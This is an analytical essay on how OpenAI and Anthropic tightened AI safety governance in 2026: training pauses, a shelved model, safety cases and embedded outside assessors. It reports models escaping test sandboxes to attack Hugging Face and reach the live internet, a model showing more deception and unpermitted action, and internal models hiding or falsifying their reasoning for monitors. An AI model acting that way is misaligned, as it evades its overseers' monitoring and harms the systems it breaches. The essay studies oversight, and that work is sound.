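OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, provides a baseline for judging the company's later changes. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the internal leaders who knew most about these risks, recommended what safeguards a model needed. The company's leadership, who were responsible for the business, could approve or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw these decisions.

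The Decoder reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as overall risk didn't rise. It added that the new framework came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Such a rule is defensible because holding back one model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But it also gives anyone who wants to launch a model a new argument for doing so each time a competitor acts carelessly.

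### The two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, in the best known of the escapes from testing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the attack as one of two signs of growing risk. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework and introduced new monitoring that needed about 20% more computing power.

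Accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI first paused its work. Axios reported in August that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the halt to July, after the news of the attack.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical, the highest risk rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra before the end of the month, but the rating required stronger safeguards first.

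The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and attacked its own defences to look for other gaps. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

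OpenAI announced this pause on 25 September and told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause ended on 1 October. A condition like this allows for careful judgement much better than a fixed date does, since the staff who investigate don't lose the argument just because time runs out. OpenAI alone decided when it was confident enough, though, which is less reassuring.

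The pause cost less than delaying a product would have. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for developers kept running normally. But OpenAI permanently abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards, even though its monitoring had raised the alarm within 15 minutes. Abandoning a frontier training run is expensive, so this decision is better evidence of a change in priorities than a blog post would be.

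### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned release, after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain named two faults, deception and acting without permission, and both were worse than in the model's predecessor. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of later models instead.

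Comparing a model with its predecessor guards against the normalisation of deviance, because a team that refuses to ship anything less honest than the last version can't lower its standard release by release. But the standard can stay too low if nobody asks whether the last version was honest enough.

Two circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel the model. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old, so customers already had a new and very capable model. The faults were also bad for business, since a company that hands its work to an AI agent doesn't want one that misreports what it did. In April 2025, by contrast, users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o, and the usage figures were also in its favour. The cancellation shows that OpenAI can abandon a nearly finished product over test results, but not what it would do about a harmful model that people love.

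There were also test scores to point to, so the decision didn't put OpenAI's 2025 promise about testers' impressions to the test.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

The September pause also shows how a safety case works. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already use them. The developer explains why a training run is safe enough, gives the evidence and states the assumptions the argument depends on.

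The argument for the September run depended on the claims that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The first claim was wrong, but the second seems to have been right. Because staff had written the claims down, they could see at once which one had failed and which other training runs depended on it. If the team had only agreed informally that the run was safe, its members could have argued afterwards about what they had meant.

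OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation. It wants structured documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A weak version of this requirement could become a formality, and the people who write the documentation usually want the run to go ahead. As a safeguard, a company could give a second team the same evidence and ask it to write the best argument against continuing the run.

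In November OpenAI went further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI now trains models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has got online, the work stops automatically, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

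Reviewing a product at several stages could help with two problems that practitioners describe. Only small repairs are possible in the last week before launch, so earlier reviews would leave time for larger ones. They would also ask people for their reasons before a launch date has committed them to a position. However, a small team could end up doing three hurried reviews instead of one. Early reviews are also limited by the reviewers' power to say no, which leadership could override in 2025.

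### Outside assessors

Outside experts had tested AI companies' models for years, mostly to see what the models could do and to find loopholes. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside experts examine how the companies train and check their models. Both had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has started to give employee-like access to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so trusted outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal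 AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto their conclusions, a point that Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises.

Those redactions were extensive. On 5 November the team published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose these removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It is far better for readers to know how much is missing, but they still have to take METR's word for most of the reasoning.

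The value of that word is disputed. In September, before the companies had announced their detailed terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. METR's main power is that it could leave and say why. The embarrassment would hurt Anthropic, but METR could probably cause it only once.

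OpenAI's programme is narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits on what it may publish |
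|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with six staff on site | Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask for redactions |
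| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |

The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for uneasy OpenAI employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The limit on publishing is sensible, since a single employee's remark may be mistaken. But a tester who is afraid of their manager can't use the assessors as a confidential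 channel.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The reported Slack channel on GPT-4o's sycophancy suggests that those messages would be very informative. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

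Some of the terms are quite strong. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce takes no payment. It will report which access requests OpenAI refused and give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, where it can also take complaints. The committee would then not rely only on the managers it oversees for information about alignment testing.

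Goodfire is the least like an auditor. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes its help but thinks its role closely resembles contract work. He argues that people should be glad about OpenAI's voluntary programme as a whole, while saying clearly that it falls short of Altman's promise.

The assessments concentrate on dangers such as deception, manipulation and models that work against their developers. Transluce's review of whether OpenAI's tests detect manipulation is the closest to the problem with GPT-4o. But Transluce can't stop a release, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A company could require its leaders to answer the assessors' findings in writing before each launch. The research on accountability suggests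 this would work best if the leaders didn't know beforehand what the assessors would say.

### Staff disagreement over unreleased models

While these programmes were starting, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating what to do about the companies' strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many staff no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought they could solve the problem, some wanted to keep such models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

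Sources told Mills that researchers were struggling to control these models even in tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several said their executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. OpenAI's spokesperson said its new requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

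Although two dozen people is a lot of sources for a news story, they are a small part of two large companies, and the most worried employees are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. The story still shows that the disagreement is about substance. In the same meeting, one person could think a model needs another month of testing while another thinks it should never have been built, and more review time would satisfy only the first.

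Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. If the strongest models are never released to the public, they won't come up at launch meetings, and the important ethical decisions will be whether to train them and which staff may use them. The public would know even less about those decisions than about launches, and Transluce's agreement rules out publishing anything about such models.

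### Why the rules became stricter

OpenAI and Anthropic may have strengthened their rules because people there thought harder about the risks, because public incidents embarrassed them, or because of the law. Each change at OpenAI had several possible causes.

| Change | Public incident | Legal or political pressure | Sign of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause and new monitoring | The Hugging Face attack | In June the US government had asked OpenAI to stagger a release | OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra was near the Critical level |
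| September pause | Reports of agents acting unexpectedly on government websites | Lawmakers wanted development to slow down | Staff found that an assumption in their safety case was false |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | A summer of reports about agents out of control | The same lawmakers, and a growing number of lawsuits | Researchers objected during testing |
| Outside assessors | The same incidents | The White House accord | Altman argued for outside opinions on safety work |

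The June request came from the Trump administration, which wanted to approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer because of security concerns (Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). But political pressure was inconsistent. In September President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Legal requirements explain some of the paperwork, such as the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But when OpenAI (2026) published that document in May, it said its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires. If so, legal requirements can't fully explain those practices, though a company facing dozens of lawsuits may want evidence that it took more care than the law requires.

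Economists often try to isolate the effect of an event by comparing a company that experienced it with a similar company that didn't. If A is the affected company and B the other, the estimated effect is

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before).

Anthropic is the obvious choice for B, the comparison company, but it had its own troubles. 北京商报 reports that in July and August Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes, then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams. It also faced much the same laws, politicians and press. No comparable company avoided all of this, so the calculation has no usable B.

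The best evidence on the question comes from the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring months before the models escaped. By their account, the warning led to no new security measures, but after the attack OpenAI accepted monitoring that used about a fifth more computing power. So careful thought by at least two people beforehand wasn't enough to change the rule, and the attack is the most likely reason it changed later.

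Even this doesn't show that embarrassment caused the change. The attack was also new evidence, and an executive who had sincerely considered the risk remote had good reason to reconsider. Changing course in response to new facts is part of reflective judgement. An outsider would need dated internal drafts and messages to tell learning from damage control. If OpenAI had been preparing the new monitoring before July, or had tightened its rules after an escape that nobody outside knew about, reflection would be the better explanation.
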